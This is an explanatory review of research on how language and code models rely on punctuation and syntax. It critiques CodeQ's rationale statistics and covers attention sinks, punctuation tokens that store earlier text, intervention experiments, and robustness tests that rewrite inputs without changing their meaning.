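The search picked conditionals three times as often as chance would predict, but punctuation less often than chance. The raw counts alone would suggest the opposite, because the search picked punctuation ten times as often as conditionals.

The CodeQ paper doesn't give the shares of context tokens. The overview of its online appendix lists a notebook on the proportions of natural language and source code but gives no figures. We therefore don't know the enrichment of punctuation in the study.

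Counts from other Python code suggest what the base rate might be. In a master's thesis, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code*, Rahman (2018) counted 23 million Python tokens from open-source projects. Separators, such as brackets and commas, made up 42.0%, operators 6.4% and keywords 5.0%. Rahman counted tokens as the programming language defines them, so a long variable name counts once. A language model may split the same name into several tokens, which lowers the share of punctuation. In *Token Sugar*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted Python tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, the program that splits text for the model, and found that keywords and symbols together made up only 25.5%.

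Punctuation accounts for about 6% of the choices in the CodeQ table. If it made up 42% of the context, its enrichment would be 0.14, and even at 25.5% it would be 0.24. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because the CodeQ prompts include English descriptions and its categories may divide symbols differently. But neither suggests that the model chose punctuation more often than chance, and both show that 36,600 choices could easily be fewer than expected.

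A base rate could also support part of the original claim. Conditionals make up only about 0.05% of the choices in the table. If they made up 1% of the context, which is a guess, their enrichment would be 0.05, so the model would be underusing them even more than punctuation. That would suggest the model makes too little use of a program's logic, which is different from relying too much on punctuation.

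Even a correct enrichment figure would not account for position. The next token in a program often depends on the few before it, which may well include a bracket, a comma or a line break. A search could therefore favour punctuation only because it is close to the predicted token. A stricter test would compare each chosen token with others at the same distance from the prediction.

### Which categories influence which

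The published paper also includes a dependency table that gives the typical probability for each pair of source and target categories. One of the most striking entries is 0.647, with exceptions as the source and punctuation as the target.

Exception-handling code deals with errors that occur while a program runs, using words such as "try" and "except". In Python, a colon has to follow "try", so a model that sees "try" and predicts a colon has learned the grammar correctly. Reading the table in the wrong direction could make 0.647 look like evidence that punctuation drives exception-handling code, which would be much more worrying.

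When punctuation is the source, the values are close to those for nouns, although a noun in a method's description ought to matter more than a comma. So the table doesn't show that punctuation has an unusual influence on other tokens, or that its influence is negligible. However, the values are probabilities of the target, which depend heavily on how easy the target is to predict. A closing bracket that the grammar requires may get a high probability from many sources, while a variable name may get a low one even from the best source.

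This may explain another result in the earlier version, where both meaningful and meaningless categories strongly influenced punctuation, operators and "return". Palacio and colleagues attribute that result to the tokens' position in a method, after the signature and sometimes at the end of the body. A simpler explanation for the punctuation is that it's easy to predict.

Loop and exception tokens also seemed to depend strongly on other tokens in their own category. The researchers attribute this to how CodeQ assigns categories. It labels a token by its place in the program's structure, so a rationale and its target can both count as "loop" because they belong to the same statement. The pattern is therefore partly a result of the labelling, and is weak evidence about whether the model understands loops.

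The two versions differ on whether English matters. The earlier one reports that code elements showed no general dependence on English words, and attributes this to the model being trained only on source code. The published version reports that models shift from syntactic cues towards the meaning of English words when the prompt changes. If so, a single total over all four prompt types hides one of the more useful findings, because reliance on punctuation may be heaviest when the prompt contains little else.

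### Does grouping the tokens make the result clearer?

Khati and colleagues argue that their categories extract "a clear signal from noisy token data", because grouping reduced the entropy of the explanations by more than 50%. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty that Feng and colleagues used in their training method. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p, it is:

```
H = −Σ p × log₂(p)
```

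Grouping outcomes can never increase entropy. If every token belongs to exactly one category, the uncertainty about the token consists of the uncertainty about its category plus whatever remains once the category is known:

```
H(token) = H(category) + H(token | category)
```

The last term can't be negative, so the entropy of the categories is at most the entropy of the tokens. This holds for any grouping, even an arbitrary one.

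If a rationale is equally likely to contain "(", ")", "if" or "else", the entropy is 2 bits. Grouping the brackets together and the words together halves the entropy to 1 bit. Grouping "(" with "if" and ")" with "else" also halves it, although those groups are meaningless. The reduction therefore doesn't show that the categories are sensible or that the explanations are more accurate.

The paper also reports a strangely high entropy of almost 10 bits after grouping, which would need at least 850 different outcomes. With 30 categories, entropy can be at most log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits, and only if every category is equally common. The counts in the frequency table are far from equal and give about 3.0 bits.

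The researchers may have measured pairs of source and target categories. Thirty categories make 900 pairs, which allow an entropy of up to 9.8 bits. This would also fit the figure before grouping, which must have been around 20 bits if grouping cut it by about half. An entropy of 20 bits needs about a million outcomes. A small model's vocabulary has far fewer tokens than that, but it has at least that many possible pairs of tokens.

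This is only a guess. If it is right, a value so close to the maximum for 900 pairs would mean that nearly all the pairs had about the same weight, so the categories would have revealed hardly any pattern.

The median probability was less than 0.012 for tokens and about 0.07 for categories. These medians probably summarise different things, so the difference may not support the related claim that grouping made the signal about six times stronger. Grouping doesn't change the values being grouped. If every category had a median of at least 0.05, at least half of all the values would be 0.05 or higher, and the overall median would be at least 0.05, not less than 0.012.

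Giving each category equal weight can produce such a rise. Suppose 98 punctuation tokens each have a probability of 0.01, one conditional has 0.07 and one loop has 0.09. The median over all 100 tokens is 0.01, but the median of the three category medians is 0.07, seven times as high, even though the token probabilities are the same. CodeQ lets users summarise the values with an average, a median, a maximum or another function, so the choice of function could account for the apparent gain.

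It would be more useful to test whether the categories predict what the model does. For example, researchers could remove all the loop keywords from a set of prompts and check whether the output changes as much as expected from CodeQ's table. They could then repeat the test, removing the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead.

### When punctuation is the right evidence

The word "meaningless" suits a stray pixel better than it suits a bracket. Consider two lines of Python:

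```
print(max(a, b)
print(max(a, b))
```

Two lines of code can contain the same names and differ only in their brackets. If one line has an unclosed bracket, the model needs to close it, while a line break can follow the other line if it is complete. Only the brackets show which continuation is correct, so a model that ignored them would write broken code.

Colons and indentation can be just as important because they show where a block begins and ends. Even the line break that Khati and colleagues found in a rationale for "else" makes some sense, because "else" often begins a new line.

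Many of the tokens a code model has to predict are syntax. In the Java code that Rahman studied, 40% of two-token sequences ended in a separator. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs*, a 2025 study of how to tell whether a model was trained on particular code, leaves out tokens such as the closing bracket and colon of a function's first line, because Python's grammar requires them. These tokens are so predictable that they reveal little about the author, and a language model can often predict them from other syntax alone.

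Syntax also accounts for much of the predictability of code. When Rahman removed separators, keywords and operators from the Python code, a model that predicted each token from the previous two needed 82% more bits per token on average. *Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019), the published version of that work, concludes that code without syntax tokens is only slightly more predictable than English. A model that learned to predict code without learning its syntax would miss much of the available evidence.

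This defence has limits, because syntax can show that a comparison should come next, but usually not whether it should be "<" or "<=". If the description asks for values of "at most 10", the model should write "<=" because of the words "at most". A rationale for "<=" that contained only commas and line breaks would be good evidence of overinterpretation, provided the same search found "at most" in better models' rationales.

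Palacio and colleagues expected a conditional in the code to explain the prediction of "else", but the "if" tokens in its rationale came from English text in the prompt. An English "if" can still be relevant, since a description such as "return zero if the list is empty" calls for a conditional. Whether it was relevant here depends on what the sentence in the prompt asked for, and CodeQ discards that context when it reduces each token to a category.

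The totals in the frequency table combine targets that grammar largely determines with targets that involve a real choice, and CodeQ would give a fairer picture if it separated them. Punctuation in a rationale is harmless when the target is a closing bracket, but it would matter much more when the choice is between two functions, particularly if the rationale left out the words that describe the task.

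### Do larger models behave in the same way?

Codeparrot-small writes code very poorly. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, it solves 3.8% on the first attempt and only 12.8% with 100 attempts at each. A model at this level may rely on shallow patterns because it has learned little else. The result is evidence about that model, but can't be extended to models that solve most of the tasks.

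The researchers had practical reasons for using small models. CodeQ has to fine-tune a model, ideally on its original training data, before explaining it, so the model's weights must be open. The search then runs the model many times for each generated token, and in the worst case the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Applying CodeQ to a commercial model would be impossible without the developer's help.

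Studies of larger models have used other methods. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, compared the attention of six models with that of human programmers. The models included GPT-4, which could solve 84% of HumanEval according to a report the paper cites, and CodeParrot-1.5B, a larger relative of the model in the CodeQ study. Two experienced programmers marked the important words in 1,138 task descriptions. The descriptions averaged 29.6 words, and the programmers agreed on about seven of them as important.

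Kou and colleagues then used 12 methods to estimate which words influenced each model. For GPT-4, whose internal workings are not public, they changed words in the description and measured how the output changed. All six models differed consistently from the programmers in the words they relied on. The team also examined 211 incorrect programs from GPT-4 and CodeGen-2.7B, and could explain 27% of the errors by attention patterns, such as too little or too much attention to particular words.

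This suggests that differences between people and models don't disappear with scale, at least up to GPT-4. But the study covers the English description, not the code's punctuation, so it can't confirm the CodeQ result. A model can also differ from programmers without overinterpreting, since it may need a word that they left unmarked because they took it for granted.

Larger models may not represent the structure of code any better either. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of chatbots that analyse code, describes earlier work by Anand and colleagues on the internal representations of code models. The models encoded relations among syntax tokens and among names, but not between syntax and names. To follow a program, a model has to connect the two, for example by linking a variable to the loop that changes it. Larger models encoded less of this structure than smaller ones, though they might store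 the same information in a form that the researchers' test could not detect.

*Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) examined four code models and found that their errors and uncertainty fell mostly on names and keywords. The models attended mainly to tokens they were already confident about. Those tokens are likely to include required punctuation, which fits the idea that models attend heavily to syntax. But attention is a poor measure of influence, as Khati and colleagues themselves argue in explaining why they used rationales instead.

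## What punctuation tokens do inside a transformer

A high importance score on a comma may reflect information the model has stored there from other words, rather than the comma itself. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates every vector at each layer. At first, the comma's vector encodes little more than the fact that the token is a comma. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, a head can copy only from the current token and earlier ones. After a few layers, the comma's vector in "John hates parties," can hold information about John, parties and dislike, and attention heads can copy that information to later tokens from the comma instead of from the words.

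One way a punctuation mark can affect the output is by giving the model evidence about what comes next. "You've finished." and "You've finished?" contain the same words, but an answer is much more likely to follow the question mark. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) labels several internal features as sentence-final full stops or sentence boundaries, which suggests that models represent such marks.

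The model may also use the punctuation mark's position to store a summary of earlier text. A full stop is convenient for this because it is the first token at which a left-to-right model has the whole sentence available. Alternatively, the position may be an attention sink, which receives a head's attention when no other token is relevant.

A model's reliance on a punctuation token can be overinterpretation only if the model uses the mark itself and the mark has no bearing on the answer. If the model uses a summary of "John hates parties" stored at the comma's position, it is relying on words that any reader would use.

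### Attention sinks

An attention head gives each visible token a raw score, then converts the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

```
weight of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens
```

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so it can't give every token zero weight. Suppose a head links objects to their verbs, and the current word isn't an object. If the five visible tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.2 and the head copies a blend of irrelevant information. If one of them scores 6 instead, it gets 99% of the weight. As long as the head copies almost nothing from that token, it has almost no effect.

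In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. One head linked direct objects to their verbs, but for words that weren't nouns it mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's output. The researchers thought it unlikely that the separator stored a summary of the passage, because over 90% of the attention from separators went to separators rather than to the passage's words.

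BERT's deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas, which Clark and colleagues tentatively attribute to how common these marks are. Punctuation may therefore serve the same purpose as the separator token, but the evidence that attention to a token has little effect covers only the separator.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They had Llama-2-13B read a 65,000-token book while keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory:

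| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first four and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but it hardly mattered which ones. Xiao and colleagues explain that the first tokens make good attention sinks because every later token can attend to them.

Attention sinks usually form on the first token, but *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that they also often form on full stops and line breaks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found, across 11 model families, that additional sinks can form in the middle layers and last for only some of the later layers. A comma could therefore have one role early in the network and another later.

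Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that gets a great deal of attention but contributes little meaning. By this definition, a full stop that holds a summary of its sentence isn't a sink, however much attention it gets. One way to check whether a token is a sink is to weight the attention it gets by the size of the vectors that the attention head copies from it. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that this weighting reduces the apparent attention to BERT's special tokens, as expected if heads copy little from them.

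Researchers are still working out what causes sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the sink in Llama-2 appears at the layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's first-token sink to three interacting parts of the network. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But other models that lack one or another of these parts still have sinks, so sinks must have more than one cause. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention requires sinks for certain tasks that depend on a trigger.

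Newer designs reduce the need for sinks by changing how attention works. Su and colleagues cite Qwen3-Next, which can scale down a head's output, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a learned term that absorbs spare attention. Sinks also matter less in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which masking the main sinks in these models caused only minor losses. Results on punctuation from older models may therefore not apply to newer ones.

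### Evidence that punctuation stores earlier text

The best evidence that punctuation tokens store information comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023). They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories. In one, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the model should favour "nervous" over "excited".

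The researchers replaced vectors in one story with vectors from a matching story in which the preferences were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed, because otherwise the model could have avoided the altered commas. They then measured how far the model's preference for the right word fell:

| Vectors replaced | Change in preference for the right word |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including its comma | −75% |
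| The words before the comma | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

Replacing the vectors at the commas had about as much effect as replacing those at the words. Because the replacement vectors also came from commas, neither the punctuation mark itself nor an attention sink that holds no information about the story can explain the effect. The heads involved still attended heavily to the commas when attention was weighted by the size of the copied vectors.

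Storage at the full stops mattered more over longer distances. In versions of the stories with full stops after the preferences, replacing the vectors at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those at the preceding words. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference, the ratio rose to 1.15.

Tigges and colleagues also tested the model on real film reviews, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. They replaced each comma's vector with the dataset's average comma vector, which keeps what commas have in common but removes what is specific to the review. Accuracy fell from 100% to 81%. Some of the drop may be due to general disruption, because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall. Doing the same to a common word such as "the" would show how much of the drop disruption explains.

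A more targeted test removed only the part of each vector that represented positive or negative feeling. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy to 62%, and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. Removing random parts at every token changed accuracy by less than 1%, so general disruption is unlikely to explain these drops.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to reconstruct the text before a full stop from the full stop's vector. They did this for seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. This reconstruction model was right every time for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", at every layer tested. It usually got over 85% of word lists and over half of more complex sentences exactly right.

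The perfect score is less impressive than it seems because the vector needs to hold only about 17 bits. That is enough to distinguish the roughly 100,000 simple sentences that 80 nouns and 16 verbs can form. The reconstruction also worked at the first layer, where the full stop's vector may contain only traces of words mixed together by the attention heads.

McCoy and colleagues point out that this test doesn't show whether the language model uses the information. Another of their experiments suggests that it may often not need to. They edited GPT-OSS's vectors so that it would respond as if a word in the prompt had been different. Editing only the vectors at that word worked almost as well as editing those at later tokens too. But when they moved a word to a different place in the sentence's structure, editing only the vectors at that word was much less effective. Later tokens, which can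 include punctuation, therefore seem to matter more for how words fit together than for which words they are.

### LLM-Microscope

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) compared how much context different kinds of token hold. Their method has three steps:

1. Run a text through a language model and collect one token's vectors from every layer.
2. Combine them into a single vector with a small trained network.
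3. Give that vector to a trained copy of the language model, which tries to reconstruct all the text before the token.

The score is the negative log probability of the true earlier text:

```
C = −log P(earlier text | combined vector)
```

A lower score means the token's vectors hold more recoverable context. On Wikipedia passages, determiners (such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in every model tested, and nouns had some of the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models may use minor words and punctuation to gather the meaning of the text. As with the reconstructions from full stops, the score measures what another network can recover, not what the model uses.

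The researchers also deleted such tokens from two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k hides the facts needed for an answer in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. In one condition, GPT-4o removed only the stopwords (common words such as "the" and "and") and punctuation that it judged safe to delete. These are the average accuracies of the four models tested, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters:

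| Text given to the models | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| No articles ("a", "an", "the") | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| No punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| No stopwords | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| No stopwords or punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Deletions chosen by GPT-4o | 38.0% | 34.2% |

The abstract singles out commas as important, but the published results don't include a test that removes only commas. Removing all punctuation lowered scores by about 1 point on MMLU and 4 on BABILong-4k, while removing stopwords lowered them by more than 5 on each. Many stopword lists include words like "before" and "after", and removing these can change the meaning of a question. Much of the loss from removing stopwords can therefore be explained without assuming that they store information.

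The results for articles also count against a simple link between how much context a token holds and how important it is. Determiners had some of the best context scores, yet deleting articles lowered scores by only about 1 point on each test, though Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BABILong-4k rose slightly, from 38.8% to 38.9%.

Razzhigaev and colleagues treat the drop in performance after GPT-4o deleted selected tokens as evidence that seemingly trivial tokens preserve context. But on BABILong-4k, two of the four models did worse with these selective deletions than with all stopwords and punctuation removed. Mistral-7B scored 31.2% with the selective deletions and 31.4% with the full removal, while Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 30.8% and 32.2%. Removing fewer tokens should do less harm, so GPT-4o may have changed something else in these long texts, or the differences may be noise.

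Deleting punctuation from a model's input can't show whether the model stores information at those tokens. Without full stops, the model has to work out where a relevant fact ends and the distracting text begins, which would lower accuracy on BABILong-4k even if it stored no summaries at full stops. And when a comma is missing, the model may store a summary at the next word instead, so accuracy could stay the same even if it normally stores summaries at commas.

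### Removing and swapping vectors layer by layer

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) changed the vectors instead of the text. They studied GPT-2 (124 million parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). Each model had to apply rules to facts, as in "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and answer true, false or unknown. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 27–45% to 93–96%.

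The researchers set token vectors to zero, one layer at a time. They considered the full stops and question marks necessary at a layer if zeroing only those tokens made accuracy collapse, and sufficient if accuracy stayed high after zeroing all the others. The layer numbers below start at 0.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
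| GPT-2 | 7 to 11 | Five of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | First and last | One of 24 (the first) |
| Gemma-2 | 12, 15 and 17 | None |

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for storage than it seems. In the example, the question mark is the last token, and a left-to-right model normally produces its answer from the last token's vector. The information needed for the answer therefore has to reach that vector by the final layer, whatever the token is. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark was necessary and sufficient by itself, so this one token may account for the whole result.

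Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. At layer 7, GPT-2 did well even when only the full stops were left. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information may pass from the full stops to the question mark at this layer. But if the question always comes last, the full stops' vectors can't contain it, and the researchers had zeroed the question too. The high accuracy would then have to come from something that predicts the answer without the question, such as a shortcut in the dataset.

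Zeroing also seems to do more than remove information. At layer 4, GPT-2 did well when only the question mark was kept, but badly when only the full stops were zeroed. Accuracy fell as the researchers kept more of the other tokens, and they suggest that these tokens "dilute" the question mark. The zeros themselves may do damage, since a vector of zeros is unlike the next layer's usual input, much as a mostly blank photograph is unlike an image classifier's. The necessity and sufficiency tests covered only punctuation, so they can't show that it matters more than an equal number of ordinary words.

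In another experiment, the researchers replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from a different prompt instead of with zeros. For example, they replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one from after "Ben is purple", then asked the model "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers yes, the full stop probably carried that fact.

When the full stop was replaced at layer 4, DeepSeek-Coder gave the answer that fitted the other prompt about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at most layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but there was hardly any effect at any layer in Gemma-2. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek-Coder, replacing the words of the first sentence stopped working well at about the layer where replacing the full stop worked best. This fits the researchers' idea that information moves from the words to the full stop, and it is better evidence than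 the zeroing results that the full stop stores information.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with shorter context windows may rely more on punctuation to compress text, but their figures don't support this. GPT-2 has the shortest window, at about 1,000 tokens. However, DeepSeek-Coder relied on punctuation more than Gemma-2 did, even though its window is 16,000 tokens and Gemma-2's is 8,000. Fine-tuning may explain some of the difference between GPT-2 and the other two models. The researchers updated all of GPT-2's parameters but used a lighter method for the others, so GPT-2 had more scope to learn a new way of storing facts.

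### Which intervention separates the roles?

Each way of changing a punctuation mark should have a different effect depending on the mark's role:

| Change | If the mark is evidence | If its position is a store | If its position is a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the mark | The output changes if the mark matters to it | The output may change, unless another token can store the summary | Little changes if there is another sink |
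| Swap it for a different mark | The output changes to suit the new mark | Little changes if the new mark can also store text | Little changes |
| Use a vector from the same mark after different words | Little changes | The output shifts towards the other text | Little changes |
| Use the average vector for that mark | Little changes | The model loses the summary | Little changes |
| Set the vector to zero | The output may change | The output may change | The output may change |

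Deleting the mark and zeroing its vector are therefore the least informative tests. Swapping the mark is the best test of whether the model uses the mark itself as evidence. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes that editing an input token shows whether a model is sensitive to it, but not where or how the model uses the information.

Testing whether a punctuation mark stores information requires replacing its vector with one from the same mark in a matching text. If putting the comma's vector from "John loves parties," into a story where he hates them makes the model treat John as liking parties, the comma's position held that preference. *Copying Before Suppression* adds that replacing a whole vector can show where important information is, but not which feature of the vector matters.

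Neither test proves that a position is a sink, because a token that does nothing would also show little change in both. A sink also has to receive a lot of attention from heads that copy little from it. Removing every available sink should seriously disrupt the model, as it did in Llama-2.

A negative result at one layer doesn't rule out that a comma stores a summary. The summary may not have reached the comma by that layer, or later tokens may already have copied it. In DeepSeek-Coder, a test that skipped layer 4 would have missed most of the effect.

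### What this means for importance scores

Attention weights are the hardest scores to interpret because a token can receive a high weight as evidence, as storage for information about other words, or as an attention sink. Gradients measure influence more directly, but they can still credit a comma for information that comes from other words. A slight change to the comma's initial vector can alter which earlier words its attention heads copy from. In "John hates parties,", the comma may then score highly because it affects how the model collects information about John.

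When a sufficient input subset contains only a comma and every word is masked, the comma cannot be storing a summary of those words. The model's confident prediction must then come from the comma itself, its position or the way the model responds to masked text.

Subsets that contain both punctuation and words are harder to interpret. If the subset is "hates" and a comma, the comma may matter only because later heads are trained to read a summary at its position. CodeQ's punctuation counts have the same problem, since its rationales can combine punctuation with words such as "if".

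Searches that start from an empty context may also add a token because it gives attention heads a place to put weight. Vafa and colleagues' fine-tuning on incomplete text should make this less likely, but some punctuation marks in a rationale may still not be evidence for the prediction.

To show that a model overinterprets a comma in ordinary text, researchers would need to replace it with another mark that preserves the meaning and find that the model's answer changes. They could then restore the comma and replace its internal vector with one from a comma that follows different words. If the answer stays the same whichever layer they do this at, the model is probably responding to the comma itself and not to a summary of the earlier words stored at its position.

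## Changing punctuation and form while keeping the meaning

Researchers can test a model's reliance on punctuation without examining its internals. They take an ordinary input, change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a comma or a space, and check whether the answer changes. Repeating this on many inputs shows how often such edits change the answer.

The main advantage over masking is that the edited input stays readable. A programmer understands `print( total )` as easily as `print(total)`, whereas a query cut down to "red" and "lin" is unlike anything people normally type. If a model fails on the version with extra spaces, missing text can't have caused the failure.

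The main difficulty is deciding which edits preserve the meaning. Removing the full stop from "She closed the door." doesn't change the meaning, but removing the comma from "No, god is good" gives "No god is good", which means nearly the opposite. A good model should keep its answer after the first edit and may need to change it after the second. A model that ignores all punctuation would do well on edits that preserve the meaning but badly on those that change it.

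Accuracy alone can hide much of the effect. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and after a harmless edit it gets ten of those wrong but ten others right. Its accuracy is still 70%, although 20 answers have changed between right and wrong. Some studies therefore report a flip rate:

```
flip rate = answers that change between right and wrong
            / inputs that the edit changed
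```

### Parsers, inference models and GPT-2

Early tests showed that some models depended heavily on punctuation. Punctuation is good evidence of a sentence's grammatical structure, at least in carefully edited text. In *Nightmare at test time*, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) found that parsers performed worse when punctuation was missing or unusual, and that neural parsers tended to be more sensitive to these changes than older ones. Neural parsers trained without punctuation did better than all the ready-made parsers whenever punctuation was nonstandard.

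In *How does Punctuation Affect Neural Models in Natural Language Inference*, Ek, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020) tested both edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it. They trained models on MNLI with punctuation and tested them without it. Two recurrent networks fell from about 72% accuracy to 43%, while BERT fell only from 83.5% to 81.6%. They removed every character that wasn't a letter or number, including apostrophes, so missing commas and full stops may not fully explain the recurrent networks' losses.

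BERT's steadiness was a weakness when punctuation changed the meaning. Ek and colleagues wrote 18 sentence pairs in which the right label depended on punctuation, and the BERT model trained with punctuation got 44.4% right. It labeled "God is good" as following from both "No, god is good" and "No god is good", possibly because it relied on the words the sentences share. The test is too small to support strong conclusions, and one reported score for other models, 48.8%, isn't possible with 18 questions.

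Rocca and de la Vega (2022), in *Evaluating the role of non-lexical markers in GPT-2's language modeling behavior*, had GPT-2 predict the next word in transcripts of 27 spoken stories. Removing punctuation lowered the accuracy of its top prediction by up to 4 percentage points, and removing capitals lowered it by up to 1 more. The model's uncertainty fell as context increased when the text had punctuation, but stayed about the same after the first ten words when it did not, possibly because the model could no longer detect where sentences ended.

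### Answering from the pattern of a sentence

A model can also rely on the grammatical form of a whole sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes this form by its parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. If questions about countries often have this pattern, a model may learn to link the pattern with geography. In one of the study's examples, a model still answers "France" when the question becomes "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern.

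The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. The facts covered places, people, organisations and creative works, and each of these four subject areas had its own sentence pattern. The researchers then tested whether the models could complete facts written in their own area's pattern and in another area's pattern. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the accuracy with the area's own pattern and the second is the accuracy with another area's.

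| Wording of the test sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

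The antonyms are the best evidence that the models disregarded meaning, since reversing what a sentence said hardly changed their answers. But accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% on sentences with random words in the same grammatical pattern, so the models probably needed familiar wording as well as a familiar pattern of parts of speech.

The Paris example is therefore not typical. Zewe's MIT news article on the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, overstates the results by reporting that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense.

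The training data also made the result likely. Shaib and colleagues used vague sentences, such as X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y, so that the words wouldn't reveal the subject area. The sentence pattern was then one of the few clues to which kind of fact was wanted, so a model that used it had learned its training data correctly. The experiment shows that models can learn to link sentence patterns with subject areas, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary training.

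To look for the same problem in finished models, the researchers built a benchmark with three steps:

1. Collect the sentence patterns used in a training dataset and put each test example into all of them.
2. For each example, separate the patterns with which the model answers correctly ("in-domain") from those with which it answers wrongly ("cross-domain").
3. Rewrite the prompts in both groups with synonyms, antonyms, random words and paraphrases, and compare the model's accuracy.

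They applied it to FlanV2, a collection of instructions used to train models. One task was to label the feeling expressed in a tweet. With synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 85% in-domain and 48% cross-domain. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick's was 33% in both cases.

Part of this gap comes from the second step. Replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym will probably leave a model's correct answer correct, whatever made the prompt easy, and will often leave a wrong answer wrong. A gap could therefore appear even if the model had never linked sentence patterns with subject areas.

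Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. The samples also seem very small. Llama-4's scores on the tweets are all multiples of a sixth or a ninth, as they would be if the researchers had tested only a handful of prompts. The study didn't cover reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

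A larger comparison suggests that sentence structure matters less in ordinary use. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rewrote MMLU questions and gave them to 23 models, including GPT-5-mini. Changing only the structure, for example from active to passive, lowered accuracy by an average of 1.64 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it by 7.72 points.

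Some of the loss from synonyms probably comes from a fault in the test. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct answer was "Hierarchy of needs", the usual name for Maslow's theory. The rewritten version changed this to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate.

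### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Researchers can be more confident that an edit preserves meaning when they work with code, because the rules of a programming language determine which spaces matter. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) uses this to test how models respond when the same program is split into different tokens.

A tokenizer splits text based on which character sequences were common in the data used to build it, so its tokens do not always match the boundaries a programmer would see. One tokenizer splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial". If a space follows the full stop, the tokens become "." and " factorial". In one translation task, adding this space changed a model's output from a wrong program to a correct one.

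The researchers used 24 rewrite rules. Eighteen add spaces where the language allows them, and six change how names are written, for example from `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. They applied one rule at a time to Java and Python programs from eight benchmarks, in which models had to fix bugs, translate code or summarise it. For the summarising task, a model also had to recreate the program from its own summary. The researchers then ran software tests to check whether the resulting code worked.

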